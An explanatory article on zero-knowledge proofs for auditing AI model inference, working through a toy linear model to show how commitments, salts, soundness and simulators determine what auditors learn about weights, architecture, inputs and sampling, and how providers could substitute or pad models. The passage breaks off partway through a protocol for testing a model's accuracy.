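# What zero-knowledge audits of AI models reveal and keep secret about weights and inputs

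## Background: commitments, proofs and what zero knowledge means

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model produced a particular output. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Another party can check the proof without seeing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Cryptographers have built such proofs for decision trees, image classifiers and, more recently, large language models. The proofs are of interest for audits because an auditor wants to know what a model did, but its owner usually will not hand over the weights.

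*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a financial institution scores credit risk with a proprietary neural network trained on sensitive data, and a regulator wants to know that it ran the right model on approved inputs. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues list three problems with having an outside examiner inspect the model. Companies may refuse to reveal the model even to auditors, the company under audit pays the auditor, and models change too quickly to be re-examined each time. Even after an audit, nothing ties the company's later answers to the model that the examiner approved. Unlike a balance sheet, which is a single certified document that everyone sees, a model keeps producing new answers, and to vouch for each one the examiner would have to keep a copy of the model and run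 it again.

Ordinary customers have the same problem. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a company could quietly save money behind a paid interface. It could use a smaller model at busy times, use coarser number formats, truncate the context, switch to a cheaper hidden prompt, or reduce the amount of reasoning. Customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service or an attacker could swap the model without the developer's involvement.

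Three parties appear throughout. The provider holds the weights, runs the model and makes the proof. The auditor checks the proof, and may be a regulator, a hired examiner or a customer. The user sends the request and receives the answer, and can also act as auditor. Keeping the input secret is separate from keeping the weights secret. In a design like *NanoZK* (2026), the provider reads every input unencrypted, even when the auditor does not.

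### A toy model

A model small enough to compute by hand will serve here and in later sections:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

The provider's model has secret weights w1 = 3 and w2 = 2 and a secret constant b = −5. For the input (4, 1), it outputs 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 − 5 = 9. The provider wants to convince an auditor that 9 is the correct output without disclosing the weights or the constant.

An auditor who sees only the formula, the input and the output learns almost nothing about the provider's honesty, because infinitely many choices of weights turn (4, 1) into 9, including (0, 0) with b = 9. The provider's claim becomes informative only once the provider has used a commitment to fix its weights in advance.

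### Commitments and salts

A commitment is a short value that the provider publishes to fix its choice of data without revealing the data. It is binding if the provider cannot later pass off different data as the original. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about the data.

The simplest candidate is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Publishing the hash of (3, 2, −5) binds the provider. It does not hide much, though. If the auditor knows that each number is a whole number between −10 and 10, there are only 21³ = 9,261 possible triples, and a laptop can hash them all and look for the match. The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the provider hashes together with the weights. A guess now has to include the salt as well, and with 256 random bits that is hopeless. (Websites that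 store salted passwords can keep the salt next to the hash. Here the provider has to keep it secret, or the auditor is back to 9,261 guesses.)

Someone guessing at a model's committed weights may not need to try every possible setting of a billion weights, which would be infeasible. In *zkLLMPoT*, a system for auditing language models after training, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the whole-number weights in one row of a matrix have a small effective range, so an auditor who suspects a particular row could recompute its commitment to check. By the same reasoning, anyone could test whether a provider's supposedly proprietary model is a copy of a public one. This is useful when the weights are meant to be public, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses an unsalted commitment precisely so that anyone can recompute it from the published files.

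Liang and colleagues do not use a hash. They use Pedersen commitments, which for the toy model would look like this:

C = 3·g1 + 2·g2 − 5·g3 + ρ·h

Here g1, g2, g3 and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how they relate to each other, and ρ is a fresh random number that serves as the salt. Without the last term, C would depend only on the weights, and anyone could test guesses at the weights against it. The last term makes C uniformly random whatever the weights are, so even someone with unlimited computing power learns nothing about them from C alone. Binding is a weaker guarantee than this. It holds only as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem in that group, because two different openings of the same C would reveal a relation among the public elements.

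Commitments also let an auditor choose test inputs after the weights are fixed. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor names the score it wants computed, the provider commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test inputs. The inputs come last because a provider who knew them before committing could tune a model to pass the test.

### Making the proof

After committing, the provider has to write the model as arithmetic constraints, equations that hold exactly when the computation is correct. For the toy model there are three, with t1 and t2 as names for the intermediate products:

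- t1 = w1·x1
- t2 = w2·x2
- y = t1 + t2 + b

A fourth condition requires that w1, w2 and b match the published commitment. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an inference circuit whose constraints recompute the hash of the secret weights and compare it with the public hash.

Real models compute with floating-point numbers, which are approximate, and the same model can return slightly different results depending on the software, on which requests share a batch and on the order of additions. Constraints need exact values. So the provider first converts the model to whole numbers. Liang and colleagues multiply each value by a public scale s, round down, and keep the remainder after division by a large prime p:

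enc(x) = ⌊s·x⌋ mod p

With a scale of 100, the weight 0.274 becomes 27. Negative numbers have p added to them, so if p were 101, −5 would become 96. The toy model still works, because 12 + 2 + 96 = 110, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 101, the same as 12 + 2 − 5.

Because the equations check only remainders, a false output can satisfy them. For the input (40, 1), the toy model's true output is 117, which is 16 modulo 101, so a provider could claim that the output is 16. Some systems avoid this by using primes so large that no intermediate value comes near them. Solberg uses a prime of about 2³¹ because small primes make proving fast, but one sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers already reaches 2²⁹. Every relation in Sable therefore includes bounds that keep both sides below the prime.

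Converting a model to whole numbers changes some of its outputs. Solberg's whole-number version of the language model Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so if a provider serves the original, the proof doesn't apply to the model people are using.

Language models also contain steps that are not sums and products, such as the exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Liang and colleagues handle these steps with lookups, constraints that require each pair of input and output to appear in a public table. The auditor rebuilds the table independently, because a provider that could choose the table could also choose the function.

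Next, the provider runs the model on the input and records the trace, the list of all intermediate values. Showing the trace would prove that the output is correct, but it would expose the weights and leave the auditor to redo the whole computation. Many recent systems instead rely on the fact that two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. Liang and colleagues treat a table of 2ⁿ numbers as the values of a polynomial in n variables. If two tables differ anywhere, their polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most n/p, where p is the prime modulus used for the arithmetic. Checking one random point can therefore replace checking the whole table. For a table of 2²³ entries, about eight million, and a prime of roughly 2²⁵⁵, the chance of missing a difference is at most about 23 in 2²⁵⁵.

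A procedure called sumcheck uses this to reduce a claim about a long sum, such as a matrix product, round by round to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point. The provider starts from the model's output and works backwards, reducing the claim about each layer's output to one claim about its input and one about its weights. The input claim becomes a claim about the preceding layer's output, and the provider proves the weight claim against the commitment. Random masks keep the values sent during the proof from revealing the weights.

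The random points have to be unpredictable, or the provider could prepare a false table that fits them. In an interactive proof, the auditor picks the points. In a non-interactive proof, the provider computes them by hashing everything it has sent so far (the Fiat-Shamir method), so the finished proof is a file that others can check later.

Finally, the auditor runs the checking program, which normally takes much less computation than proving. Sable takes 92.5 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core to verify them.

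### Public statement and witness

The public statement is everything the auditor needs to check the proof. The witness is the information the provider uses to make the proof but does not reveal.

| | Toy model | Language model audit by Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3, 2, −5 | weights, intermediate values and score |
| Public statement | the formula, the commitment C, the input (4, 1), the output 9 | the architecture, the scoring rule, the test sequences, the commitment to the weights, the claimed score |
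| Witness | 3, 2, −5, the salt, the products 12 and 2 | weights and intermediate values |
| Proved | the numbers behind C turn (4, 1) into 9 | the committed model gets this score on these sequences |

Designers choose what to make public and what to keep secret. Liang and colleagues make the architecture public. Song tries to keep it secret, along with the hidden prompts and hidden reasoning of a commercial service. Song's public statement includes the request, the visible response and the usage counts that the customer receives anyway. *NanoZK* allows the auditor to see either the input itself or only a commitment to it.

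### Completeness and soundness

A proof system is complete if an honest provider with a true statement can always make a proof that the auditor accepts. Without completeness, a rejected proof would not be evidence that the statement is false or that the provider is dishonest.

Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. A provider committed to 3, 2 and −5 cannot get the auditor to accept 10 as the output for (4, 1), except by luck. Solberg puts the soundness error of Sable's interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, stress that for soundness the auditor has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. It need not trust the provider or know what program the provider runs.

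With a Pedersen commitment, every possible triple of weights matches C for some value of ρ. The statement "there are weights behind C that turn (4, 1) into 10" is therefore literally true even if the provider committed to different weights, although the provider cannot find the ρ that goes with them. For this reason, cryptographers usually require knowledge soundness, which means that one could in principle extract a complete witness from any provider that reliably convinces the auditor. Since the provider cannot know two openings of C, the weights in that witness must be the ones it committed to. Song explicitly requires this stronger property because the claim in that system is that the provider holds a valid trace.

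### Zero knowledge and the simulator

A proof has zero knowledge if the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the public statement. "Learns nothing" is hard to define directly, so the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues requires that the auditor could have produced, without the provider, everything it sees during the proof.

In their example, the prover claims that a number y is not a residue, meaning that it is not the remainder of any square after division by a fixed number x. The verifier secretly flips a series of coins. For each head it sends the prover a random square, and for each tail a random square times y, both modulo x. The prover has to say how each coin landed. If y is not a residue, the two kinds of number are different, so a capable prover gets every coin right. If y is a residue, the two kinds look identical, so the prover can only guess and gets all n coins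 right with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

The answers contain only the results of the verifier's own coin flips. The verifier could therefore have written out the whole conversation alone, by flipping the coins, computing the numbers and filling in the answers it already knew. A procedure that does this is called a simulator.

Suppose the verifier cheats and sends 42 in place of the first number. The prover's answer then reveals whether 42 is a residue, which the verifier may have had no practical way to find out. The simulator fails because it cannot produce that answer. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition has to hold even against a verifier who breaks the rules, so they concluded that this protocol may not be zero-knowledge and built another one. Liang and colleagues require protection only against an auditor who follows the procedure but may then try to recover the weights from what it received.

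For the toy model, the simulator gets the public statement, which consists of the formula, C, the input (4, 1) and the output 9, but not the weights. Suppose it can still produce transcripts, complete records of the proof, that no feasible test can distinguish from real ones. Then the auditor cannot learn from a real transcript that w1 is 3. Any method for extracting the 3 from real transcripts would either also work on simulated ones, which were produced without the weights, or fail on them and so distinguish the two.

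An auditor can still trust a real provider's proof even though a simulator can write a convincing transcript without the weights, because the provider has to commit before it learns the random challenges. The simulator can choose the challenges first and fit the rest of the transcript around them. In the security argument for non-interactive proofs, it can do this by setting the outputs of the hash function.

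Zero knowledge does not protect anything the simulator receives as input. The toy model's simulator receives the equation 4·w1 + w2 + b = 9, so zero knowledge does not hide what that equation reveals. In a serious design, the simulator receives more. Song allows it to see what the ordinary interface returns, the model commitment and its updates, upper bounds on sizes, the provider's refusal rules and deadlines, and a public log of outages.

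A proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Sable is sound, but its proofs contain unmasked values computed from the trace. Solberg recommends it in its present form for models whose weights are already public.

### From number theory to neural networks

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero knowledge in a 1985 extended abstract, and their first examples were number-theoretic puzzles like the one above. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. NP contains the statements that a computer can check quickly once it has the witness, including "these committed weights turn this input into this output". Such proofs took decades to become practical. Peng and colleagues start their history of machine-learning proofs with SafetyNets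 in 2017, followed by a system for decision trees in 2020 and zkCNN, for image-recognition networks, in 2021. In 2024, zkLLM handled language models of 13 billion parameters, at just under fifteen minutes per inference. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. By Solberg's account, it keeps the weights hidden and produces a proof of about 18.8 megabytes per request.

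## What the auditor sees and what stays hidden in one proof

In most proposals for auditing a commercial language model, the weights are secret and the auditor knows the input, often because the auditor is the customer who wrote it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the auditor's check in this case as a function:

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π) → accept or reject

The auditor holds the architecture A (the types, sizes and order of the model's layers), the input x, the output y, the commitment Com(W) to the weights, and the proof π. The first four make up the public statement, as in the toy model. The auditor also needs the number format and rounding rules. Many proof systems add a verification key, a short digest of the constraints that makes checking fast.

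### What the auditor receives

A salted weight commitment hides the weights, but it can reveal how many pieces the provider committed to. In *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), the provider commits separately to each tensor, a table of numbers that enters, leaves or passes between layers. The auditor can count these tables without seeing the numbers in them.

The auditor already knows the input x. However, x has to contain everything the model read, and commercial services often put their own instructions before the user's request. Under the function above, those instructions would have to be public too. Song moves them out of the input by having the provider commit to them along with the weights. The proof then shows that the model read the user's request combined with the committed instructions, which stay hidden.

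The output always carries some information about the weights, like the toy model's equation 4·w1 + w2 + b = 9.

Rounding rules have to be public because they help determine which output is correct. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with softmax. Two scores have true probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and their exponentials are 1/2 and 1. With a scale of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing each by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. Dividing the sum by the scale first rounds it to 2, and the probabilities come out as 1/4 and 1/2. Multiplying each exponential by the scale again before dividing by the sum gives 333 and 667, which is about right. An auditor who doesn't know the rule can't tell which of these three answers an honest provider should have returned. The rules disclose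 the precision of the version of the model that the provider proves. Song counts the number format of the deployed model as a secret worth protecting.

The verification key looks like random data, and nobody can read the architecture directly from it. But the key usually follows mechanically from the constraints, so anyone can test a guess at the architecture by building its key and comparing the two. The auditor has to do a similar check, because the provider could claim that a key belongs to the toy formula when it belongs to a version without the constraint y = t1 + t2 + b. The provider could then prove any output. Song's checking program therefore compares the hash of the circuit description (the full list of constraints) with a value the auditor fixed beforehand. In Song's tests, it rejected descriptions with a constraint deleted.

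Some systems also use setup values computed from a secret number. Whoever computes them must then destroy the number, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use values from a public ceremony with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Because the values work for any circuit, they reveal nothing about a particular model.

If the proof itself is zero-knowledge, its contents reveal nothing beyond the fields above, although its size, its timing or a failure to produce it may still leak something. Without zero knowledge, the contents can leak private information. Solberg estimates that a proof like Sable's, used on a closed model, would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

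### What the provider keeps

The activations, the intermediate results inside the model, are just as sensitive as the weights. In the toy model, they are the products 12 and 2, and seeing them for a single answer would be enough to recover the entire model. An auditor who also had the input (4, 1) could divide 12 by 4 and 2 by 1 to get w1 = 3 and w2 = 2, then subtract the products' sum, 14, from the output to get b = −5.

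A language model's last layer produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks a token. If the proof covers the sampling step and the customer receives only the token, the logits can stay in the witness. If the proof stops at the logits, the provider has to reveal them so the auditor can check the choice of token.

Sampling uses random numbers, and the auditor needs some assurance that the provider didn't pick them to get a preferred answer. In the setting that Gong and colleagues describe, a public seed fixes these numbers, but it also reveals information about the logits. One common method adds a random number to each logit and returns the token with the highest total. Suppose the numbers for two tokens are 0.2 and 1.5, and the model returns the first token. Anyone with the seed can recompute those numbers and conclude that the first logit is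 at least 1.3 higher than the second. Without the seed, the returned token reveals much less. Song keeps the sampling key secret and commits to it, and warns that anyone who obtained a leaked key could use every response they know to derive constraints on the logits.

### ZK-DeepSeek

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this pattern to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, converting it into a model named ZK-DeepSeek. The provider commits to the weights by publishing their hashes. The model is far too large for one set of constraints, so the provider cuts each matrix into segments, proves each segment separately and merges the proofs in pairs until a single proof covers the whole answer.

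Wang gives no formal list of public statement and witness, but the design implies this division:

| Public statement | Witness |
|---|---|
| the constraints for each component, with their dimensions, lookup tables and rounding rules | the weight matrices and normalization weights |
| hashes of the weights | the activations, including the cached results from earlier tokens |
| a hash of each token's embedding | the scores that decide which parts of the model process a token |
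| the input tokens | the logits, if the provider returns only tokens |
| the result | |

In this model, an embedding is a list of 7,168 numbers that represents a token. The public hashes let the auditor check that the model processed the user's prompt. Wang doesn't mention salting the hashes, so anyone could check them against an open model's embeddings, as with any unsalted commitment.

Wang claims confidentiality only for the parameters, not for the architecture or the prompt. Even the parameters are not secret in this example, because DeepSeek had already released the weights and Wang also published the converted model. ZK-DeepSeek only partly demonstrates the method on a model of commercial size, since Wang benchmarked individual components and not a complete answer. The component proofs were all between 32 and 36 kilobytes, whatever they covered.

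One of those components also shows why a real model's activations have to stay hidden. It multiplies the activations for 24 tokens, 7,168 numbers each, by a weight matrix with 7,168 rows and 512 columns. An auditor who saw this step's inputs and outputs would get, from each token, one linear equation for the 7,168 unknown weights in each column. Rounding aside, 299 requests of 24 tokens would be enough to solve for all 3.67 million weights, as long as the equations were independent.

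Wang doesn't say whether the proof hides which parts of DeepSeek-V3 process each token. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Each mixture-of-experts layer chooses eight of 256 experts per token. The proof has to compare the chosen experts' weights with their published hashes, and an auditor who could see which hashes it used would know where each token went. The comparison could take place inside the proof with the choice hidden. Song treats routing as a secret and has the proof look up weights by a hidden index.

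### Why the architecture is usually public

The provider writes the constraints from the architecture, so an auditor who has the constraints can work out the architecture. The toy model's three constraints are two multiplications by secret weights and one sum with a secret constant, so the auditor knows that the model has two inputs, three parameters and no non-linear step. The auditor is missing only the parameter values, which are 3, 2 and −5.

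Chen and colleagues' compiler automatically translates a model file into a graph of basic blocks, such as addition, matrix multiplication and table lookup, with connections showing where each result goes next. Each type of block has its own check. For an addition, the auditor confirms that the commitments to the two inputs add up to the commitment to the output, while a matrix multiplication needs a longer series of tests. The auditor has to know which check applies to which commitments, and that amounts to a diagram of the model. The layers of a language model repeat, so the auditor can easily count them. The system can merge many block proofs into one short proof, but this doesn't hide the diagram.

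ZK-DeepSeek's constraints show the auditor the width of 7,168, the 128 attention heads, the 256 experts and the rule for choosing eight of them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues likewise say their system hides the weights "but not architecture", and they list the exposed architecture as one of its two major limitations. The architecture settings are also public in Anthropic's FlashProve, according to Song.

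How much this matters depends on the company. DeepSeek published its architecture anyway, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point to Twitter, which released its algorithm but not the model weights. A provider with a standard design would lose little, but sometimes the design is the valuable part. DeepSeek-V3 saves memory by storing a compressed version of the text it has processed so far, and Wang's constraints include separate matrices for compressing and expanding it. If DeepSeek had wanted to keep this technique secret, the first public proof would have revealed it. Competitors could also calculate the parameter count from the dimensions and use it to estimate the cost of serving an answer.

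### Two ways to hide it

One option is padding. Providers agree on a template larger than any of their models, and each fills the unused part with weights that do nothing. A template for the toy model might be

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + b

with w3 and w4 secretly set to 0. The auditor learns only that the model has at most four inputs.

This works for language models too, as Gong and colleagues show, though they present it as an attack. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its results to what it received:

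X′ = X + H·W_O

X″ = X′ + F·W_2

X is what enters the layer, H comes from its attention step, F comes from its feed-forward step, and W_O and W_2 are weight matrices. If both matrices contain only zeros, the layer's output X″ equals its input X. A provider with a 30-layer model could therefore fill a 64-layer template with 34 such layers, and the commitment would hide the zeros. Gong and colleagues also make a model wider without changing its answers, by confining the numbers that affect them to a small part of each layer.

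The concern is that a provider could advertise and charge for the large model while running the small one. The algebra is the same whether padding is used for fraud or for privacy. Which one it is depends on what the provider told its customers about the model's size. An auditor who accepts padding can no longer check size from the architecture. Padding also wastes computation, since the provider has to prove all 64 layers even though it needs to run only 30 to answer.

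The other option is to make the architecture part of the witness. The provider commits to a program, a list of operations, and proves that it followed the program without showing it. Every step then needs a constraint that allows any operation. For a machine that can only multiply and add, two constraints per step will do:

s·(a·b) + (1 − s)·(a + b) = c

s·(1 − s) = 0

The second constraint forces the secret switch s to be 0 or 1. The step multiplies a and b if s is 1 and adds them if s is 0. The toy model takes four steps, with switches 1, 1, 0 and 0 and results 12, 2, 14 and 9. The auditor sees four identical steps and can't tell which ones were multiplications. The proof also has to hide which earlier results go into each step. The provider has to commit to the program first, or it could run a different program for every request. Each step has to include constraints for operations it doesn't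 perform, and a language model needs many more than two kinds of operation.

Song's *FlashProve-Next* combines elements of both approaches. The provider puts tables describing the layers, including their types and dimensions, in the same commitment as the weights. A one-time setup proof shows that the tables are well formed, and later proofs look up entries by hidden index. The public part is a profile with upper limits on sizes. Song wants to hide the number of layers, their width, the number format, the routing and even whether the model is a mixture of experts.

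In the current system, the profile for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, still fixes the coarse dimensions, so an auditor who knows the profile knows the model's rough shape. Song leaves hiding the type of architecture for later work. It would require one common set of slots for dense models, mixtures of experts and several kinds of attention. The full-response proofs so far are for two small dense models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Song also tested a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, but only individual components and with public weights.

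### What a repeated commitment reveals

If two answers come with valid proofs against the same C, the same weights produced both, because the provider can't open C in two ways. Customers can compare commitments to find out whether they are using the same model, and a regulator can check that the model it approved is the one answering the public. Competitors can also date every update by watching for a new commitment.

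The reverse doesn't hold. A provider can commit to unchanged weights again with a fresh salt, and the new commitment will look unrelated to the old one. With Pedersen commitments, it can then show that nothing changed by publishing the difference between the two salts, ρ′ − ρ, since anyone can check that

C′ − C = (ρ′ − ρ)·h

This reveals nothing about the weights themselves.

Reusing the salt after a real update would leak information about what changed. Suppose the provider changes b from −5 to −4 and keeps ρ. The other terms cancel, so C′ − C = g3, and the auditor can see that b went up by one and that w1 and w2 stayed the same. In a large model, the auditor could use the same method to guess a small update that changed only a few weights.

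Song lets outsiders see that an update happened but tries to hide what changed. The system's public identifier is a salted hash of the commitments to the weights and to the volatile configuration, which includes the hidden instructions and the sampling key. Changing either the weights or an instruction therefore produces a new identifier, and the accompanying certificate is the same size in both cases. An outsider can see that the provider changed something on a certain day, but not whether it was a new model or a reworded instruction.

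The identifiers can also reveal differences between products. In Song's design, service tiers that differ only in scheduling share an identifier, while a tier with a different number format needs its own. A customer who buys two tiers can compare their identifiers to learn whether the higher price buys a different configuration or just a shorter wait.

If the provider published a separate unsalted hash for each weight matrix, every update would also reveal which matrices had changed. A single hash over all of them would avoid this. Wang's public embedding hashes have the same weakness, because a fine-tuned model that kept its predecessor's embeddings would be recognizable as its descendant.

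### Item by item

The table assumes secret weights and an input known to the auditor.

| Item | Visible or hidden | What it discloses about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment | visible | no weight values, if salted; which answers came from the same weights, and when the provider changed something |
| Input | visible | nothing by itself |
| Output | visible | some information about the weights with every answer |
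| Architecture | visible in most systems | layer types, layer count, widths and the declared number of parameters |
| Number format and rounding rules | visible in most systems | the precision of the version that the provider proves |
| Verification key | visible | a way to test guesses about the architecture |
| Proof | visible | nothing further, if it is zero-knowledge and its size and timing don't depend on secrets |
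| Sampling seed | public in the setting of Gong and colleagues, secret in Song's | if public, limits on the differences between logits |
| Choice of experts | hidden in Song's design, unclear in Wang's | if visible, which parts of the model handled each token |
| Weight values | hidden | if visible, the whole model |
| Activations | hidden | if visible, enough equations to solve for the weights |
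| Logits | hidden, if the proof covers the choice of token | if visible, a score for every token in the vocabulary |

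## Hiding weights and hiding inputs are different problems

In the audits described so far, the auditor knows the input and only the weights are secret. A proof of inference can also hide the input, either alone or along with the weights. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such proofs for classifiers that handle ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, and sorted these possibilities into three settings.

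### The three settings

In each setting, whoever makes the proof publishes a hash of the secret part:

| Setting | Published hash | What the auditor sees for the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden input, public weights | hash of the input | 3, 2, −5, the output 9 and the hash of (4, 1) |
| Public input, hidden weights | hash of the weights | (4, 1), the output 9 and the hash of (3, 2, −5) |
| Hidden input, hidden weights | both hashes | the output 9 and the two hashes |

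The constraints have to recompute each hash, so Kang and colleagues use Poseidon, a hash function designed to need few constraints. Hashing the weights still took about as much work as the inference itself. Without that hash, proving their most accurate classifier's result for one image took 41 minutes, and verifying the proof took ten seconds.

Hiding a value and committing to it are separate choices. *Visibility*, a documentation page for ezkl, which is software that makes proofs of inference, lists the options for the input, the weights and the output. A developer can mark each one private, which lets the prover pick any value, or hashed, which requires the value to match a hash in the proof file. The default is a private input, private weights and a public output. For the toy model, a proof with these defaults shows only that somebody knows five numbers for which w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b = 9.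 Anyone can find such numbers, for example by setting b to 9 and the rest to 0, so the proof is evidence of almost nothing even though it keeps all five numbers secret.

ezkl also lets the developer build the weights into the constraints, where the verification key works as a commitment. This avoids the cost of hashing, but every new version of the model then needs a new key.

### Hidden from whom

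*Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI models while they run, defines a proof of inference as showing that a specific model produced an output "without revealing the model weights or the inputs themselves". The definition does not specify who the weights and inputs are hidden from.

A proof hides data from the auditor but not from whoever makes the proof, because that party has to run the model on the input. A provider that proves its own service, as in *NanoZK*, therefore reads every prompt. An AI company's proofs don't help a hospital keep its patients' notes from that company, but they might help keep the notes from a regulator checking the company.

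| Case | Who makes the proof | Who sees the weights | Who sees the input | What the proof can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user checks an answer | the provider | the provider | the user and the provider | the weights, from the user |
| A third party audits users' traffic | the provider | the provider | the user and the provider | the weights and the inputs, from the auditor |
| A user proves a result on private data with a public model | the user | everyone | the user | the input, from the auditor |

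In the first case, hiding the input serves no purpose because the person checking the proof wrote the input. The second case is the only one in which hiding it protects someone other than the party making the proof.

In the third case the user runs the model and proves the result instead of the provider, which is possible only because the weights are available. Kang and colleagues give an example from legal disputes. A judge orders a company to hand over all documents that match some description, and the requester supplies a classifier that recognizes them. The company publishes a hash of each document, runs the classifier on all of them and hands over the matches. It also proves that the classifier rejected the rest. The requester learns how many documents there were, but doesn't read the ones that didn't match.

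### Inputs that belong to the provider

The input is everything the model reads, and some of it may come from the provider, as Song's hidden instructions do. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with another example, a funding agency that scores applications with a language model and a rubric. The agency keeps the rubric from applicants so that they can't game the scoring. When an applicant checks the proof of a score, the application can be part of the public statement, but the rubric has to stay in the witness.

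The agency also has to commit to the rubric before it sees the applications. Suppose that in the toy model x1 = 4 comes from the applicant and x2 is the agency's secret. With weights of 3, 2 and −5, the output is 7 + 2·x2. Even if the agency has committed to those weights, it can
 give this applicant any odd score if it can choose x2 after seeing the application, such as 9 with x2 = 1 or 21 with x2 = 7, and attach a valid proof each time.

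If the agency rents its model from another company, it may want to keep the rubric from that company too. A proof can't do this, because the company has to read the rubric to run the model.

### One large secret and many small ones

Weights are a single secret with a single owner. Every proof uses the same weights, so a leak too small to matter in one proof can add up over thousands, as in Solberg's estimate for unmasked proofs. The owner can limit this leak, though, by choosing how many proofs to publish.

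Inputs are small secrets belonging to many different people, most of whom had no say in the design of the proof system. Each input usually appears in only one proof, so less information about it can accumulate across proofs, but a single leak can still expose someone's medical question.

Inputs are also much easier to guess than weights. Someone who has the unsalted hash of a four-digit code can find the code in at most 10,000 tries. A date of birth within the past century has about 36,500 possibilities. ezkl warns of such dictionary attacks wherever a developer chooses a hashed input. Long prompts are harder to guess, but many requests are forms in which the guesser already knows every field except one.

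The system in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) has this problem with bank records. It publishes a commitment to each customer record used in training, covering 23 features and whether the customer defaulted on a payment. The commitments are binding but not hiding, so anyone who knows a customer's 23 features can compute the commitment for both outcomes and see which one matches. Sharma considers guessing infeasible for data that varies a lot but "a real concern" for yes-or-no features, and suggests adding a random value to each commitment.

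*NanoZK* describes one version with this weakness and one without it. In the simpler version, the provider publishes a plain hash of the activations after each layer, and the argument that these hashes hide the prompt holds only if the prompt is hard to guess. In the version with the full security proof, the provider makes a Pedersen-style commitment with fresh randomness and then hashes the commitment, which protects even a one-word prompt.

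The provider needs one salt for the weights and a separate salt for each input. To confirm that a published hash belongs to their own request, a user has to know the salt. If the provider used the same salt for everybody, that user could test guesses about other people's requests. Identical requests would also produce identical hashes, so an auditor could count how often people asked the same thing.

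The main guess someone can test about hidden weights is whether they are a copy of a public model's. An unsalted hash of the whole model reveals only exact copies, because changing one weight produces an unrelated hash. A provider caught this way has probably been passing off somebody else's model as its own, which is a different kind of harm from exposing a customer's code.

### Where a hidden input came from

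An auditor who sees only the hash of an input can't tell whether the input is genuine. In the legal example, the company could hash random pictures in place of its real documents and truthfully prove that none of them matched. Kang and colleagues say that their protocol gives no guarantee against this.

Their remedy is a signature from a source that the auditor trusts. A government office, for example, could sign each document's hash when it creates the document. In ezkl's example, which uses a photograph, the auditor checks that Alice signed the hash and that the image with that hash contains a cat. The auditor can check the signature outside the proof, because both checks refer to the same published hash. If the data is guessable, the source has to salt the hash before signing it and give the salt to the prover.

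The link between the two checks is easy to get wrong. Sharma's system commits to the same table of records twice, by column to check that training was done correctly and by row to check whether records came from the bank. The protocol doesn't force the two sets of commitments to contain the same data, so a dishonest company could pass the first check with one dataset and the second with another. Sharma lists closing this gap as the most important remaining work.

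A signature also shows only who vouched for the data. A camera that signs its photographs will sign a photograph of a screen.

Where no trusted source exists, Kang and colleagues have the company commit to its whole collection of documents at the start and let the requester inspect a few at random. For ordinary requests to a model, the natural source is the user. Without a record from users, a provider facing an audit could invent harmless prompts and prove that it answered them honestly. In Kang and colleagues' protocol for paid predictions, the customer deposits hashes of its inputs with an escrow service and sends the inputs to the provider, which checks them against the hashes. If the customer later disputes an answer, the provider's proof must match the deposited hashes.

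### The auditor's own secret

Sometimes the auditor has an input to hide. Evaluators keep their test questions secret because a model that has seen them in training will score better than it should. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) add that a test, such as one of hacking ability, may contain material that would be dangerous if it leaked. They use the term "mutual privacy problem" for cases where each side needs something the other wants to keep private, and find that existing methods for outside evaluation rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

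A proof of inference doesn't solve this problem, because the provider can't prove anything about questions it hasn't received. Kang and colleagues' protocol for testing a model's accuracy goes as follows:

1. The provider commits to its architecture and weights, and the customer publishes a hash of the test set.
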